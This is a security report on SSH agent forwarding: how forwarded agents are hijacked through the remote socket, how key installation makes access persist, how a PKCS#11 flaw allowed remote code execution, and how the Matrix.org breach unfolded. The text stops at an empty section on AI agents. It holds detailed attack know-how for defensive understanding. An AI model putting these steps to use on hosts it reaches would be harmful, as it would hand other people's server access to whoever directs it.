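# Hijacking of forwarded SSH agents when AI agents work on remote hosts

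## What SSH agent forwarding does

Secure Shell (SSH) is a protocol for logging in to another computer and running commands on it over an untrusted network. Administrators use it to reach servers, and Git, the version-control program, can use it to fetch and send source code. Many users log in with a cryptographic key instead of a password. They often keep the key in the SSH agent, a small background program that makes the signatures a login requires. Agent forwarding lets software on a remote machine send signing requests to the SSH agent on the user's own computer.

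Agent forwarding is convenient, but it also makes hijacking possible. Hijacking is the use of a forwarded SSH agent by anyone other than its owner, or for a purpose the owner did not intend. The risk has existed as long as the feature has, but the software on the remote machine may now include an AI agent, a language model that runs commands and uses tools to carry out a task, often under its user's own account.

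The word "agent" has two unrelated meanings in this subject. Bortzmeyer (2026), in *RFC 9987*, a French note on the new standard for SSH agents, points out that they have nothing to do with the agentic AI now in fashion. An SSH agent holds keys and signs when a program sends it a request. It does not plan or initiate anything. In this report, "SSH agent" always means the key program, "AI agent" always means the model, and "agent forwarding" refers to the SSH agent.

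### Public-key login and host keys

A user who logs in by public key has two matching keys. The private key makes signatures and the public key can only check them, so the user can share the public key freely. Each server that should admit the user keeps a copy of the public key, usually as a line in a file under the user's account. Users often put the same public key on many servers for convenience.

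*The Secure Shell (SSH) Authentication Protocol* (Ylonen and Lonvick, 2006) requires the server to check that the key is valid for the account and that the signature is correct. If both checks pass, the server must accept the request, although it may then require further proof, such as a password. Neither check establishes who or what caused the signature to be made, so the server treats any correct signature from a valid key as the user's.

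The client signs a block of data that begins with the session identifier, a hash that both machines compute during the key exchange at the start of the connection. The identifier is unique to that connection, so someone who records a signature cannot replay it on another one. Every new login needs a new signature, which requires either the private key or something that will sign with it.

The server has its own key pair, the host key, and signs the initial key exchange with it. On the first connection, the user's client shows the host key's fingerprint and prompts the user to confirm. On later connections, it compares the host key with the copy it saved. This protects the user against another machine posing as the server, but not against an intruder who has full control of the real server and can therefore use its host key.

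### Why keys sit in an SSH agent

Users often store their private key in an encrypted file, and then have to type a passphrase each time they connect so that the client can sign with the key. With an SSH agent, they unlock the key once, usually with the command `ssh-add`, and the SSH agent keeps it in memory and signs with it from then on.

In OpenSSH, a widely used free implementation of SSH, the agent is called `ssh-agent`. According to OpenBSD's manual page, *SSH-AGENT(1)*, the program starts with no keys, can hold several at once, and makes them available to the SSH client automatically. Unless the user sets a limit, a key stays loaded for as long as the program runs, so a key the developer loaded in the morning for one server is still loaded when they connect to a different one in the evening.

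SSH agents worked this way for years without a formal standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, issued one only in May 2026, as RFC 9987, *Secure Shell (SSH) Agent Protocol* (Miller, 2026). *SSH Agent Protocol* (Miller, 2026), a draft from that February, describes the protocol as already a de facto standard and says the document's purpose is to record what existing programs do. Miller argues that SSH agents improve security as well as saving typing, because a small dedicated program has a smaller attack surface than a full SSH client or server with a key loaded into it, and the operating system can give the agent special protection.

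The protocol is simple. A program sends a request and the SSH agent sends a reply; the SSH agent never sends anything unprompted. Besides listing keys and signing, there are requests for adding and removing keys and for locking the SSH agent with a passphrase. On Unix-like systems the requests travel through a Unix socket, an endpoint that appears in the file system and through which programs on the same machine exchange data. An environment variable, SSH_AUTH_SOCK, holds the socket's path, and programs look there to find the SSH agent. (Windows usually has a named pipe in place of the socket.)

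The SSH agent protocol has no login step. As Miller notes, a program that can communicate with an SSH agent can usually use its keys. Protection comes from outside the protocol, through file permissions on the socket or an operating system check on which user is connecting. This is sensible on a laptop with one owner, but forwarding creates a second way to reach the agent, on a machine whose permissions other people may control.

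### Why users forward it

The need for agent forwarding arises when a user has logged in to one machine and wants to connect from there to another. The second server accepts the user's key, but the key is on the user's laptop. The same problem occurs when the user is logged in to a remote machine and fetches from a private Git repository, because the Git server requires a signature and the remote machine has no key to sign with.

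SSH agent forwarding exists so that users don't have to copy their private keys to remote machines. Anyone who can read a remote machine's disk, or a backup of it, can take a key stored there. If the key has a passphrase, they can then take as long as they like to guess it. OpenBSD also explains in its manual that forwarding lets users avoid storing authentication data on other machines.

A thread on the openssh-unix-dev mailing list, *Location of socket for agent forwarding on remote machine configurable*, describes a user who builds software on a remote machine that he trusts. The build needs the keys on his own computer, but it runs in a chroot, a confined view of the file system that didn't include the forwarded socket in the machine's `/tmp` directory. He got round this by running a relay program, `socat`, to connect a socket inside the chroot to the one outside. His workaround was legitimate,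 but it shows that any program that can open the forwarded socket can let others use it.

The rest of the subject is easier to follow with one concrete setup. This one is an invention for illustration, not a recorded case. A developer has a laptop whose SSH agent holds a single private key. The company's internal network sits behind a bastion, a host through which users must pass to reach anything inside. Inside are:

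- a work host, where an AI agent edits code and runs tests for the developer;
- a Git server with the company's private repositories;
- 30 production hosts, which run the company's service.

All of these machines accept the developer's one key, as does the bastion. From the work host, the key gives access to 31 other machines: the Git server and the 30 production hosts. This count excludes the bastion because the developer has already passed through it. Of these 31, the AI agent's task requires access only to the Git server.

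### One forwarded login, step by step

In this example, the laptop connects directly to the work host, without the bastion. Forwarding is off by default, according to Linux Audit's *SSH ForwardAgent option*. The developer turns it on for one connection with `ssh -A`, or for chosen hosts in a configuration file. A program on the work host then fetches code from the Git server. The messages below follow Miller's specification.

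1. The laptop's SSH client connects to the work host, checks its host key and logs the developer in. It opens a session, and before any shell or command starts there it sends a request for agent forwarding. The standard name of this request is `agent-req`; older software knows it as `auth-agent-req@openssh.com`. OpenSSH's *release 10.3* uses the standard names where the server offers them and keeps the old ones for servers that do not.

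2. If the SSH server on the work host accepts, it creates the forwarded socket and sets SSH_AUTH_SOCK in the developer's session to the socket's path. The path has moved recently. Up to version 10.0, OpenSSH put these sockets in `/tmp`; OpenSSH's *release 10.1* (2025) moved them to `~/.ssh/agent`, in the user's home directory, so that a process confined to a few directories including `/tmp` would no longer get the use of the keys by accident.

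3. Git starts an SSH client on the work host. That client reads SSH_AUTH_SOCK and connects to the forwarded socket, exactly as it would connect to an SSH agent on the same machine. The work host's SSH server responds by opening a channel back through the existing encrypted connection to the laptop (`agent-connect`, or `auth-agent@openssh.com` in the older naming). The laptop's client joins this channel to the local SSH agent.

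4. The client on the work host sends message 11, a request for the list of keys. The SSH agent replies with message 12: the number of keys, then each public key with a comment, which is often a file name or an e-mail address. No private key is in the reply.

5. The client connects to the Git server, checks the Git server's host key and completes a key exchange, which yields a fresh session identifier. It usually asks the Git server first whether the developer's public key would be acceptable. On a yes, it assembles the data for the login and sends message 13, a signing request, to the forwarded socket.

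6. The request travels to the laptop. The SSH agent there signs the data with the private key and replies with message 14, which contains the signature. If it lacks the key, or is otherwise unable or unwilling to sign, it replies with message 5, a failure.

7. The client on the work host puts the signature into its login request. The Git server makes its two checks, both succeed, and the fetch begins.

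On the Git server, this appears as an ordinary login by the developer from the work host's address. The laptop may show no sign of it, because by default the SSH agent signs without a prompt.

Miller points out that the message in step 3 that opens the channel to the laptop contains no identifier for the session it came from. If the developer has two sessions open over the same connection, the laptop's client cannot determine from that message which session a request belongs to, or which program on the work host sent it. The client must refuse such channels when the user neither requested nor wants forwarding, but once the user has requested it, the protocol provides no way to distinguish between them further.

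### What a signing request contains

The signing request in step 5 has a key, some data and a field for flags. For a login, the data are the fields that Ylonen and Lonvick prescribe, in a fixed order. With the invented setup and a key of the common Ed25519 type, the request looks like this:

| Part of the request | Content in the example |
|---|---|
| Message type | 13, a signing request |
| Key | The developer's public key, which tells the SSH agent which private key to use |
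| Data: session identifier | The hash from the key exchange between the work host and the Git server |
| Data: message type | 50, a login request |
| Data: user name | `git` |
| Data: service | `ssh-connection` |
| Data: login method | `publickey` |
| Data: signature included | TRUE |
| Data: algorithm | `ssh-ed25519` |
| Data: public key | The developer's public key again |
| Flags | 0 (the two flags in the standard apply only to RSA keys, an older type) |

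The table has no row for the destination. The session identifier belongs to one connection with one server, but it is a hash, and the host name can't be recovered from it. A request for a login to a production host would differ only in its session identifier and perhaps its user name. An SSH agent that receives only these fields can't distinguish the fetch the developer wanted from a login to production. OpenSSH has added extensions that let the SSH agent identify which host key a connection used. Destination constraints, which limit where a key may be used, depend on these extensions.

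The protocol defines the data field only as the data to sign, so it does not have to hold a login request. The OpenBSD manual mentions another legitimate use, signatures made with `ssh-keygen`. It also describes a safeguard for FIDO keys, which are stored on a hardware device and can also be used to log in to websites. Unless such a key was made for SSH, `ssh-agent` by default uses it only on data that look like an SSH login or an `ssh-keygen` signature. Without this rule, forwarding the SSH agent could also forward the ability to log in to websites.

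### With a bastion in between

In the full setup, the developer cannot reach the work host directly. Developers often run `ssh -A` on the laptop to reach the bastion, then again on the bastion to reach the work host. The seven steps then happen twice, and the bastion and the work host each have their own forwarded socket. A signing request from the work host goes first to the SSH client on the bastion. That client passes it to the bastion's forwarded socket, and the first connection carries it to the laptop. The signature comes back the same way.

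The developer notices no difference, but the bastion, which was only meant to let the developer through, can now also obtain signatures from the laptop. It needs them only for the second login.

### The private key stays and the power to sign travels

In all of these exchanges, the private key stays in the memory of one program on the laptop. Only the public key, the data to sign, and signatures cross the connection. The OpenBSD manual's statement that passphrases and private keys "never go over the network" is accurate.

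The protection that agent forwarding gives keys is easy to overestimate. Miller states a narrow design aim, that someone with unprivileged access to an SSH agent should not be able to copy the keys in it, and adds that this may not stop an attacker from stealing the *use* of those keys. For logging in, the difference is mostly how long the access lasts. A thief with a copy of a key can log in next month from anywhere, while someone who can reach the forwarded socket needs the connection to the laptop to be up and a signature for each login. Each of those signatures works as well as one the developer requested. This access can also outlast the session in which the developer asked for forwarding, since Miller permits a client to go on accepting requests after that session has closed.

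While the developer stays connected with forwarding on, the work host can in practice log in as the developer at all 31 onward destinations, even though no private key is on its disk. Miller calls this a transitive trust relationship, because trusting the work host with the SSH agent makes every server that accepts the key depend on the work host too. He advises users not to forward to hosts they do not fully trust, and asks people who write SSH agents to add more controls so that users have more than an all-or-nothing choice.

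## How a forwarded SSH agent is hijacked

To hijack a forwarded agent, an attacker only has to open the forwarded socket on the work host and send it the same messages that Git's SSH client sends. They don't need a flaw in SSH or the developer's passphrase. In *SSH agent restriction*, a 2022 note on OpenSSH's defences, Miller describes the usual attack, in which a user forwards their SSH agent to a host that an attacker controls, and the attacker uses the keys to log in to another host. He writes that attackers exploit SSH agents frequently, but gives no cases or counts. One known case is the 2019 attack on Matrix.org, an open messaging project.

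### Who can open the forwarded socket

On Unix-like systems, every process runs under a user account, and file permissions determine which accounts may open a file or a socket. The SSH server restricts the forwarded socket to the account that logged in, so a colleague with a separate, ordinary account on the work host cannot open the developer's socket.

File permissions do not stop root, the administrator account. According to DragonFly BSD's manual page for the `ssh` command, anyone who can bypass file permissions on the remote host can reach the user's SSH agent through the forwarded connection. This includes an intruder who has gained root, the company's own administrators, and any colleague with full `sudo` rights. A bastion is particularly exposed because many people pass through it, and whoever has root there can use every SSH agent forwarded to it at that moment.

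A process running under the developer's own account can open the SSH agent's socket without root access. OpenBSD warns in its manual that the socket is "easily abused by root or another instance of the same user". Permissions are set by account, so the developer's text editor, a test suite, the install script of a downloaded package and an AI agent that shares the account all have the same right to open the socket. Similarly, if three administrators log in to a server under one shared account called `deploy`, each of them can use the SSH agents that the other two forward.

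The program doesn't need to have SSH_AUTH_SOCK set either. That variable only holds the socket's path, and the operating system controls access by checking which account the program runs under. A process that started before the developer logged in can search the directory where the sockets are and open one. Clearing SSH_AUTH_SOCK for a single program therefore doesn't remove its access.

In the protocol standard, Miller mentions another possible guard, in which the program that owns a socket checks which account is connecting to it. This does little against a hijack. On the laptop, the developer's own SSH client connects to the SSH agent to pass on a request from the work host, so the check finds the right account. On the work host, a process under the developer's account would also pass the check, and root can start such a process at any time.

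### What a hijacker can do while the connection is up

The hijacker can begin by requesting the list of keys. The SSH agent lists every key it makes available, not just the one the developer needs on the work host. If the developer has also loaded a key for a personal server or a customer's network, the hijacker can normally see and use that key too.

The list doesn't show which servers accept the keys, but anyone can probe a server to learn whether it accepts another user's public key, according to *SSH-Passkeys*, a proposal for using the web's passkeys with SSH (Kayali, Schmitt and Roesner, 2025). The probe needs no signature, so the laptop receives no signing request until the hijacker logs in to a server.

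The login works the same way as the Git fetch described earlier, except that the hijacker chooses the server and may also choose the account name. If a production host accepts the developer's key for its root account, the hijacker can log in there as root.

The work host's position in the network also helps the hijacker. In the invented setup, the work host and the production hosts are all behind the bastion, so a login from the work host to production doesn't have to pass through it. If the company requires a one-time code at the bastion as well as a key, the developer will have typed that code in the morning, and the hijacker, connecting from the work host, won't be prompted for one.

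Miller explains in his 2022 note that the hijacker can also use the SSH agent from other hosts through a relay such as `socat`, which the user with the chroot build ran for a legitimate purpose. The relay provides no additional keys, and every request still travels through the compromised host. But the hijacker can now log in from their own machine to any server that machine can reach, such as a public code-hosting service that the work host's firewall blocks.

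Miller points out that people increasingly use SSH keys to sign Git commits and other data, as well as to log in. A hijacker could therefore get a valid signature on a commit the developer never wrote. It would be worse if the SSH agent held the key of an authority that issues SSH certificates, which are public keys that servers accept because a trusted authority has signed them. The hijacker could then get a certificate for their own key and log in to any server that trusts that authority.

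The protocol also has requests that do damage without giving access. Miller's standard recommends that an SSH agent carry out a request to remove all its keys, regardless of its other restrictions on clients, so that a user can clear them quickly in an emergency. A hijacker could send the same request and leave the developer's agent without keys. This is a nuisance and easy to undo, but it shows that a forwarded socket allows more than signature requests.

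### What ends with the connection, and what lasts

Once the laptop's connection closes, the forwarded socket has nothing behind it and new signing requests fail. Some results of a hijack persist anyway:

| What the hijacker wants to do | While the connection is up | After it closes |
|---|---|---|
| Start a new login with the developer's key | Possible at any reachable server that accepts the key | Not possible |
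| Continue a login that is already open | Possible | Possible until that session ends |
| Obtain a signature on a commit or other data | Possible if the SSH agent agrees to sign such data | Not possible, but earlier signatures stay valid |
| Log in with a new key installed on a server | Possible | Possible until someone removes the new key |
| Copy the developer's private key through the protocol | Not possible | Not possible |

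The hijacker cannot stock up on login signatures for later use, because each one fits only a single connection.

A login that is already open, however, no longer depends on the laptop. According to Miller, OpenSSH's client connects to the SSH agent, authenticates, and then closes that connection. After that, the session runs directly between the work host and the server. If the hijacker logs in to a production host at 17:55 and the developer shuts the laptop at 18:00, the hijacker's session continues.

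The hijacker can use that session to install their own key, which turns a few seconds of access into indefinite access. Someone logged in as the developer can normally edit the account's list of accepted public keys, usually `~/.ssh/authorized_keys`. The hijacker generates a new key pair and adds the public key to that list. From then on they log in with their own private key and no longer need the laptop, its SSH agent or the developer's key. They can repeat this on all 30 production hosts with one short login to each.

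Adding a key does not always give the hijacker lasting access. Some administrators keep the lists of accepted keys where users cannot change them, and a Git server that offers only Git commands does not let the hijacker edit the file. The hijacker also needs a network route to the hosts, which a key installed on the bastion could provide. Where the method works, replacing the developer's key does not remove the hijacker's access, because the hijacker's key is on a separate line and the server still accepts it.

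### The private key does not reach the remote host

The manual page distributed with DragonFly BSD states that an attacker cannot obtain key material from the SSH agent. The attacker can, however, perform operations on the keys that let them authenticate, according to the same warning as quoted in *Safer SSH agent forwarding*. People often describe forwarding as though it sent the keys themselves. Kayali and colleagues, for example, call the feature "key forwarding" in their discussion of bastions and write that the intermediate host "has access to all the user's key material". This is incorrect if "key material" has its usual meaning, the private keys.

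Kayali and colleagues conclude from the claim that users must not enable forwarding for untrusted servers, and that advice is still sound. Their statement that a user who has to go through a bastion "must" configure forwarding is harder to defend. OpenSSH's ProxyJump option carries an encrypted connection through the bastion without giving the bastion access to the SSH agent, and Miller recommends it over forwarding.

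A hijacker uses the developer's key without copying it, so an investigator who searches the work host for a stolen key will find nothing and may wrongly conclude that the key was never at risk. Traces of the attack are more likely to be in other servers' login records and lists of accepted keys. Closing the connection does not undo the harm, even though the key never left the laptop.

Kayali and colleagues observed people exposing their private keys, but not through agent forwarding. They asked 40 computer science students to set up access to a server, half with ordinary SSH keys and half with passkeys. In the group with ordinary keys, 20% gave away their private key by mistake, including one who uploaded it to an online document service.

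The SSH agent protocol has no message that returns a private key, but Miller warns in his standard that signing can leak information about the key through small differences in timing or power use. An attacker who can request as many signatures as they like has many chances to measure these differences. Miller is mainly concerned with an attacker on the same machine as the SSH agent. Measuring over a network would presumably be harder, and he cites no case in which anyone recovered a key through a forwarded socket. He recommends that SSH agents use cryptographic code that resists these measurements.

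### What the socket move in OpenSSH 10.1 changed

In October 2025, OpenSSH moved the forwarded socket from `/tmp` to `~/.ssh/agent` to end confined programs' unintended access to it (OpenSSH, 2025). A web browser, for example, may restrict itself to a few directories so that a hostile page that takes control of it cannot read the user's documents. Those directories often include `/tmp`, because programs keep temporary files there. The browser runs under the user's account, so file permissions allowed it to open any SSH agent socket it found in `/tmp`.

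The move does not stop root, which can enter the developer's home directory as easily as `/tmp`. It also does not stop an unconfined process under the developer's account, which can list `~/.ssh/agent` and open any socket it finds there. Nothing changes for other ordinary users, since the permissions already kept them out.

The new location may even give some confined programs access to the forwarded socket. The user on the openssh-unix-dev mailing list needed his relay because his chroot build could not see `/tmp`. Miller replied in August 2025 that the new location might have solved the problem or at least made it simpler. That user wanted the build to use his keys, but a sandbox or container meant to isolate a program may now also contain a working forwarded socket if it includes the developer's home directory and runs under the developer's account.

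The location of a forwarded socket depends on the SSH version on the work host, because the SSH server there creates the socket. A developer who upgrades only the laptop will still find forwarded sockets in `/tmp` on an older server. Miller's reply also confirms that the SSH server has no setting for the path. The `-T` option of `ssh-agent` puts the socket back in `/tmp`, but it affects only the socket that `ssh-agent` itself creates.

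### When the remote host attacks the user's machine

An attacker normally uses the SSH agent on the laptop to get into other servers. The forwarded socket can also give the attacker access to the laptop itself, because it carries more than requests to list keys and sign data.

One of these requests adds keys from a smart card or other hardware token. To communicate with the token through a standard interface called PKCS#11, OpenSSH's SSH agent loads a shared library, a file of program code, from a path given in the request. Loading a library usually runs some of its code, so a remote host that can send this request can make the user's machine run code.

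OpenSSH added this feature in 2010 and at first did not check the path. *CVE-2023-38408* (2023), an advisory from the security company Qualys, recounts that Jann Horn reported the resulting flaw in 2016 as CVE-2016-10009. An attacker who controlled the remote host and could also place a malicious library on the user's machine could make the SSH agent run it. OpenSSH responded by restricting libraries to a list of permitted locations, by default the system library directories under `/usr/lib` and `/usr/local/lib`. An attacker cannot normally write to these directories, and their files usually come from the operating system's packages.

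Qualys found in 2023 that this was not enough. Many legitimate libraries have side effects when a program loads and immediately unloads them, and some of those effects persist. The researchers controlled little more than which libraries the SSH agent loaded and in what order, but they combined four of these side effects to run code of their choice on the user's machine.

Qualys demonstrated the attack on Ubuntu Desktop 22.04 with three extra packages from Ubuntu's official collection, and had a second demonstration for version 21.10. In Qualys' shorter announcement, *CVE-2023-38408*, Abbasi (2023) describes other Linux distributions as likely vulnerable and probably exploitable, although Qualys acknowledges in the full advisory that it had not examined any. Red Hat's *CVE-2023-38408* partly supports the broader claim, since the company found that remote code execution was possible in at least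 some circumstances on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 6 to 9.

The two companies describe the conditions differently. Red Hat says the attacker must also be able to write to the user's file system, which fits the 2016 flaw. But the attack Qualys demonstrated used only libraries already installed, and OpenSSH's *release 9.3p2* (2023) lists only two conditions: certain libraries must be present on the victim's machine, and the user must have forwarded the SSH agent to a system the attacker controls.

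OpenSSH loads these libraries in a helper process, separate from the one that holds the private keys, but Red Hat notes that the attacker's code still runs with the privileges of the user who runs the SSH agent. The code could therefore read the developer's files, including any key files, and send requests to the SSH agent directly. The attacker would then no longer need the forwarded connection and may be able to copy keys, which an ordinary hijack does not allow.

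Qualys sent OpenSSH a draft of the advisory on 6 July 2023, and OpenSSH released the fix 13 days later in version 9.3p2. Besides removing the main condition for the attack, the release made the SSH agent refuse, by default, any request from a remote client to load a PKCS#11 library. A month later, according to FreeBSD's change log, OpenSSH 9.4 added a smaller restriction by requiring requests to give the library's full path. Previously, the system could search for the library by name.

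The refusal of remote requests depends on the laptop's SSH client marking forwarded connections, because the SSH agent cannot otherwise distinguish remote requests from local ones. OpenSSH's client has marked these connections since version 8.9, but a user who forwards the socket with another tool may lose the protection without noticing. The marking has also failed in OpenSSH itself, where a bug fixed in *release 10.5* (2026) let remote clients load PKCS#11 libraries if the connection began while the SSH agent was locked.

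The vulnerable program runs on the laptop, so the version installed there is what matters for this attack. Updating only the work host does not protect the developers who connect to it. When a user asked whether turning forwarding off would also be sufficient, Miller (2023) replied in *Announce* that someone who got past the file permissions could still attack locally, but that this was highly unlikely. He still recommended the release notes' workaround of starting `ssh-agent` with an empty list of permitted libraries.

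## The Matrix.org breach and other recorded cases

Matrix.org runs the oldest and largest server on the Matrix messaging network as a free public service. In April 2019, the team removed an attacker who had gained root on much of its production network of roughly 30 hosts. The next month, it published a long and frank account of the breach and its own mistakes, so readers can follow a real hijack from start to finish.

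### From Jenkins to the production hosts

The attacker got in through Jenkins, a program that builds and tests software automatically. Matrix.org kept its Jenkins server public so outside contributors could see the results, but it had missed a security advisory. On 13 March 2019 the attacker used a known flaw, CVE-2019-1003000, to run their own code on the server.

From there the attacker took over a build machine attached to Jenkins, an old Mac Pro that tested the project's phone apps. It accepted SSH connections from the internet so that remote staff could administer it. The attacker installed their own key on it and set a trap for anyone who logged in to the `jenkins` account with agent forwarding on. The trap would use the forwarded SSH agent to log in as root to as many other hosts as it could and add the attacker's public key there.

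On 4 April at 12:32 GMT, 22 days after the first break-in, a team member logged in to the build machine to do administration and forwarded their SSH agent to conveniently reach other machines from there. The attacker put most of their keys in place through this one login. A trap running as `jenkins` would not have needed root on the build machine.

The attacker compromised two more hosts on 5 April by hijacking another developer's SSH agent while that developer was logging in to a production server. The first hijack probably made the second hijack possible, because it had given the attacker root on production hosts where other people logged in.

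Most of the attacker's activity on the hosts took place between 4 and 6 April. They seemed to be looking for credentials to use in further attacks, and copied the team's encrypted password manager database. They also left backdoors, including a hidden shell with root privileges.

### Discovery, rebuild and defacement

Nobody noticed the hijack when it happened. On 9 April a security researcher who had come across the Jenkins server through Google told the team that it was out of date. The team updated it the next day, looked for signs of an attack, and found an SSH key it did not recognise in root's account on the build server. The key was missing from the team's own database of keys. It was also in `authorized_keys2`, an obscure file name left over from an old version change in OpenSSH. The same key was in the same place on 19 hosts. (It isn't clear whether the 19 include the two hosts taken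 on 5 April.)

The team began locking the attacker out at about 2 am on 11 April. An intruder with root could have changed anything, so the team then replaced every host, including those that looked untouched, and set out to replace every password and key. The main server was running on new machines by 1 am on 12 April. Because the attacker had reached the production database, the team logged out all users, and anyone without a backup of their encryption keys lost access to their encrypted message history.

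At around 5 am UTC that morning, the attacker replaced the Matrix.org website with their own page by pointing its domain name at a site hosted on GitHub. They did this without breaking into the new machines, using a key they still had for the project's account at Cloudflare, which managed the domain name. The team believed it had replaced this key during the rebuild, but Cloudflare's settings page had changed a staff member's personal key instead of the administrative one.

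The compromised hosts also held the keys the project used to sign its software packages. The team found no sign that the attacker had tampered with packages or source code. But Google offered no way to replace a compromised signing key, so the team had to abandon its Android app and publish a new one, losing the old app's ratings, reviews and download count. By then the attacker no longer needed anyone's SSH agent, since the hijacks had given them root. The later damage came from the keys they installed and the secrets they found.

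### The decisions that allowed it

Several team members had configured their SSH clients to forward the SSH agent to every host whose name ended in `.matrix.org`. The team later gave their reasoning as "what can we trust if not our own servers?" and called it a massive mistake.

The Matrix.org team had followed the usual advice to forward only to trusted hosts. GitHub's guide warned against enabling forwarding for every host, and the team had enabled it only for its own. Clockwork's *When ForwardAgent Can't Be Trusted* remarks that many articles call forwarding safe only if the intermediate hosts are trustworthy, but that few explain the danger.

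This rule should depend on who controls a machine at the moment of login, but people read it as a question about who owns the machine. The team owned the Mac Pro on 4 April, but the attacker controlled it. A single setting for the whole domain also gives an internet-facing build machine the same access to the SSH agent as a well-guarded database server, although few administrators would say they trusted the two equally. The team does not say whether the login on 4 April used this setting or a one-off `ssh -A`, but the trap would have worked with either.

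Two other decisions made the hijack much more damaging. Individual SSH keys opened a very wide range of hosts, and the servers let root log in over SSH, the default in the team's Debian Linux image. The trap could therefore directly reach root's list of accepted keys on each host. If the team member's key had opened only three hosts and root login had been disabled, the trap would have reached only three ordinary accounts.

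The team had meant to fix these problems. In August 2017 it had left a former employer's well-run data centre at short notice and set up plain Debian machines, which its developers administered. When it hired an operations specialist in March 2018, it told the new staff to concentrate on separate systems for a commercial hosting service and for the French government. Those systems had stricter SSH settings and barred root login, and the team found no evidence that the attacker had compromised the commercial service's hosts. This is only weak evidence that the settings protected them, because the new systems were also almost entirely separate from the old ones.

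*The Problem with SSH Agent Forwarding* quotes one of the GitHub issues the attacker opened, in which they wrote that "complete compromise could have been avoided" if developers had been barred from using agent forwarding. The attacker is not an impartial source, but the dates support the claim. They controlled Jenkins from 13 March but gained most of their access to the other hosts only after the forwarded login three weeks later.

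The Matrix.org team says the breach would not have happened if it had kept Jenkins patched, although an unknown flaw could still have let someone in. Even with Jenkins unpatched, a ban on agent forwarding would probably have confined this attacker to the build systems. But the team also kept unencrypted passwords and service keys in a configuration repository, with copies in most accounts on most servers, so an attacker with more time might have found another way into production.

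### What the team changed

The team's long list of remedies includes many that are unrelated to SSH agents. The table shows the main remedies by the fault they address. When the team published the list, it had completed some of them and was still working on others.

| Measure | What it does |
|---|---|
| Turn agent forwarding off on all servers | Removes the forwarded socket that the trap relied on |
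| Use ProxyJump to pass through a host, and a limited "deploy key" stored on the server for regular copying or private code | Removes the usual reasons for forwarding |
| Give each user several keys with narrow rights, and bar root login | Reduces what a hijacker can reach |
| Require a second factor, such as a physical token, for SSH | Makes a signature from the SSH agent insufficient for a login |
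| Manage every account's accepted keys centrally and watch for changes | Makes it harder for a hijacker to install a lasting key, and easier to notice one |
| Put SSH behind a private network and bastions | Stops an outsider from using an installed key directly from the internet |
| Patch regularly, and replace Jenkins with another service | Addresses the original break-in |
| Encrypt stored secrets, and sign releases on an isolated machine | Limits what an intruder finds on a compromised host |

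Only the first two rows deal with forwarding itself. The next three would limit a hijack that happened anyway, and would help just as much against a stolen key file. The last three concern other weaknesses in the network.

Some of these measures are weaker on their own than they look. The team moved the lists of accepted keys to a directory that ordinary users cannot change, but the Matrix.org attacker logged in as root and could have written there too, so this measure also depends on the ban on root login. Similarly, anyone with root on a server can turn forwarding back on there, so it is safer if users also stop requesting it from their own computers. A second factor stops a hijacker only at servers that require it, so the servers behind the bastion must require it too.

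The team also considered having the SSH agent ask for confirmation before each use, but noted that some SSH agents lacked the option and that a hijacker might slip in a request alongside a legitimate one.

### Other recorded cases

Another place to look for cases is ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. Its entry on SSH hijacking, MITRE's *Remote Service Session Hijacking* (2020), covers any takeover of someone's existing SSH connection, including through a forwarded agent. The entry lists only the malware MEDUSA under "procedure examples", where the catalogue records known uses of a method.

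MEDUSA is a rootkit, software that hides an intruder's presence on a machine. *Cloaked and Covert* (Boonyakarn, Chew and colleagues, 2024), a report from the security company Mandiant, describes its use by an espionage group with suspected links to China that had taken control of its victims' virtual machines. On these machines, MEDUSA could record login credentials as users authenticated. The group also installed altered versions of the SSH client and server that saved passwords to a hidden file. These methods differ from the Matrix.org attack, although MITRE's *MEDUSA* (2025) uses a phrase that sounds like it, stating that the rootkit can capture SSH credentials "via SSH hijacking".

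In another variant, the group used MEDUSA to start its own SSH server. Code injected into the real SSH server checked incoming data for a particular version string and passed matching connections to the attackers' server through a Unix socket unrelated to any SSH agent. Boonyakarn and colleagues say the group did this to collect credentials for later use. Turning off agent forwarding would not have prevented this theft. The group also reused a victim's private key for encrypted web traffic after stealing the key from a compromised network device.

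The ATT&CK entry's description of the method cites four sources, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's copy, *T1563.001 SSH Hijacking*. Judging by their titles, only the Matrix.org post-mortem reports a breach. Another copy, Y-Security's *T1563.001 SSH Hijacking*, dates two of the others, Adam Boileau's work on hijacking SSH after an intrusion (2005) and B. Beuchler's article on hijacking SSH agents (2012). So the method had been public for years when the attacker set the trap on the Mac Pro. The entry cites the Matrix.org breach as a reference but does not list it among its procedure examples.

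SecurityWeek's *New 'Sandworm_Mode' Supply Chain Attack Hits NPM* describes a more recent and more relevant case. Unknown attackers published malicious code in 19 packages on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages, using names that developers might type by mistake. The code was a worm that spread itself mainly by using stolen npm and GitHub credentials to add malicious code to other projects. As a fallback, according to CyberInsider's *new sandworm mode worm unleashed on the npm ecosystem*, it abused SSH_AUTH_SOCK to clone repositories.

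This worm could hijack an SSH agent without stealing any key. On a developer's laptop, SSH_AUTH_SOCK normally points to the local SSH agent. If the developer installed the package on a remote host during a forwarded session, the variable would point to the forwarded SSH agent instead, and the worm could use it without extra code. Neither article reports that this happened, so the worm is not a second recorded breach through a forwarded SSH agent. It is evidence, however, that attackers now build SSH agent hijacking into malware that spreads automatically.

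### How common hijacking is

The Matrix.org breach is the only one found so far with a detailed first-hand account of a forwarded SSH agent being hijacked. More such accounts might be expected if attackers exploit SSH agents frequently, as Miller has stated. He said this while introducing a feature to restrict SSH agents, so he had a reason to stress the danger. As an OpenSSH developer, he may also know of unpublished attacks.

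Few cases are likely to be published even if hijacks are common. A hijacked login looks like an ordinary one by the key's owner, and the attacker doesn't take a key file. The Matrix.org team could reconstruct the attack partly because the attacker had left the same unfamiliar key on 19 hosts. The team had also begun giving staff separate keys for different devices, which it says helped the investigation. An intruder who used a forwarded SSH agent once and installed nothing would leave much less evidence, and investigators might record only that the intruder had used valid credentials. Victims also rarely publish as much as Matrix.org did, and an intrusion report that mentions a forwarded SSH agent only in passing may never be added to a catalogue like ATT&CK.

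The recorded cases do not show that hijacks are common, and one well-documented breach is not enough to estimate how often they happen. The breach does show that a single forwarded login can give an attacker access to most of a network within a day, and that the attacker needs only an unpatched build server and some patience. Without an incident rate, anyone deciding whether to forward an SSH agent is better off asking who or what can run code under the account they are about to log in to.

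## What changes when an AI agent runs on the host

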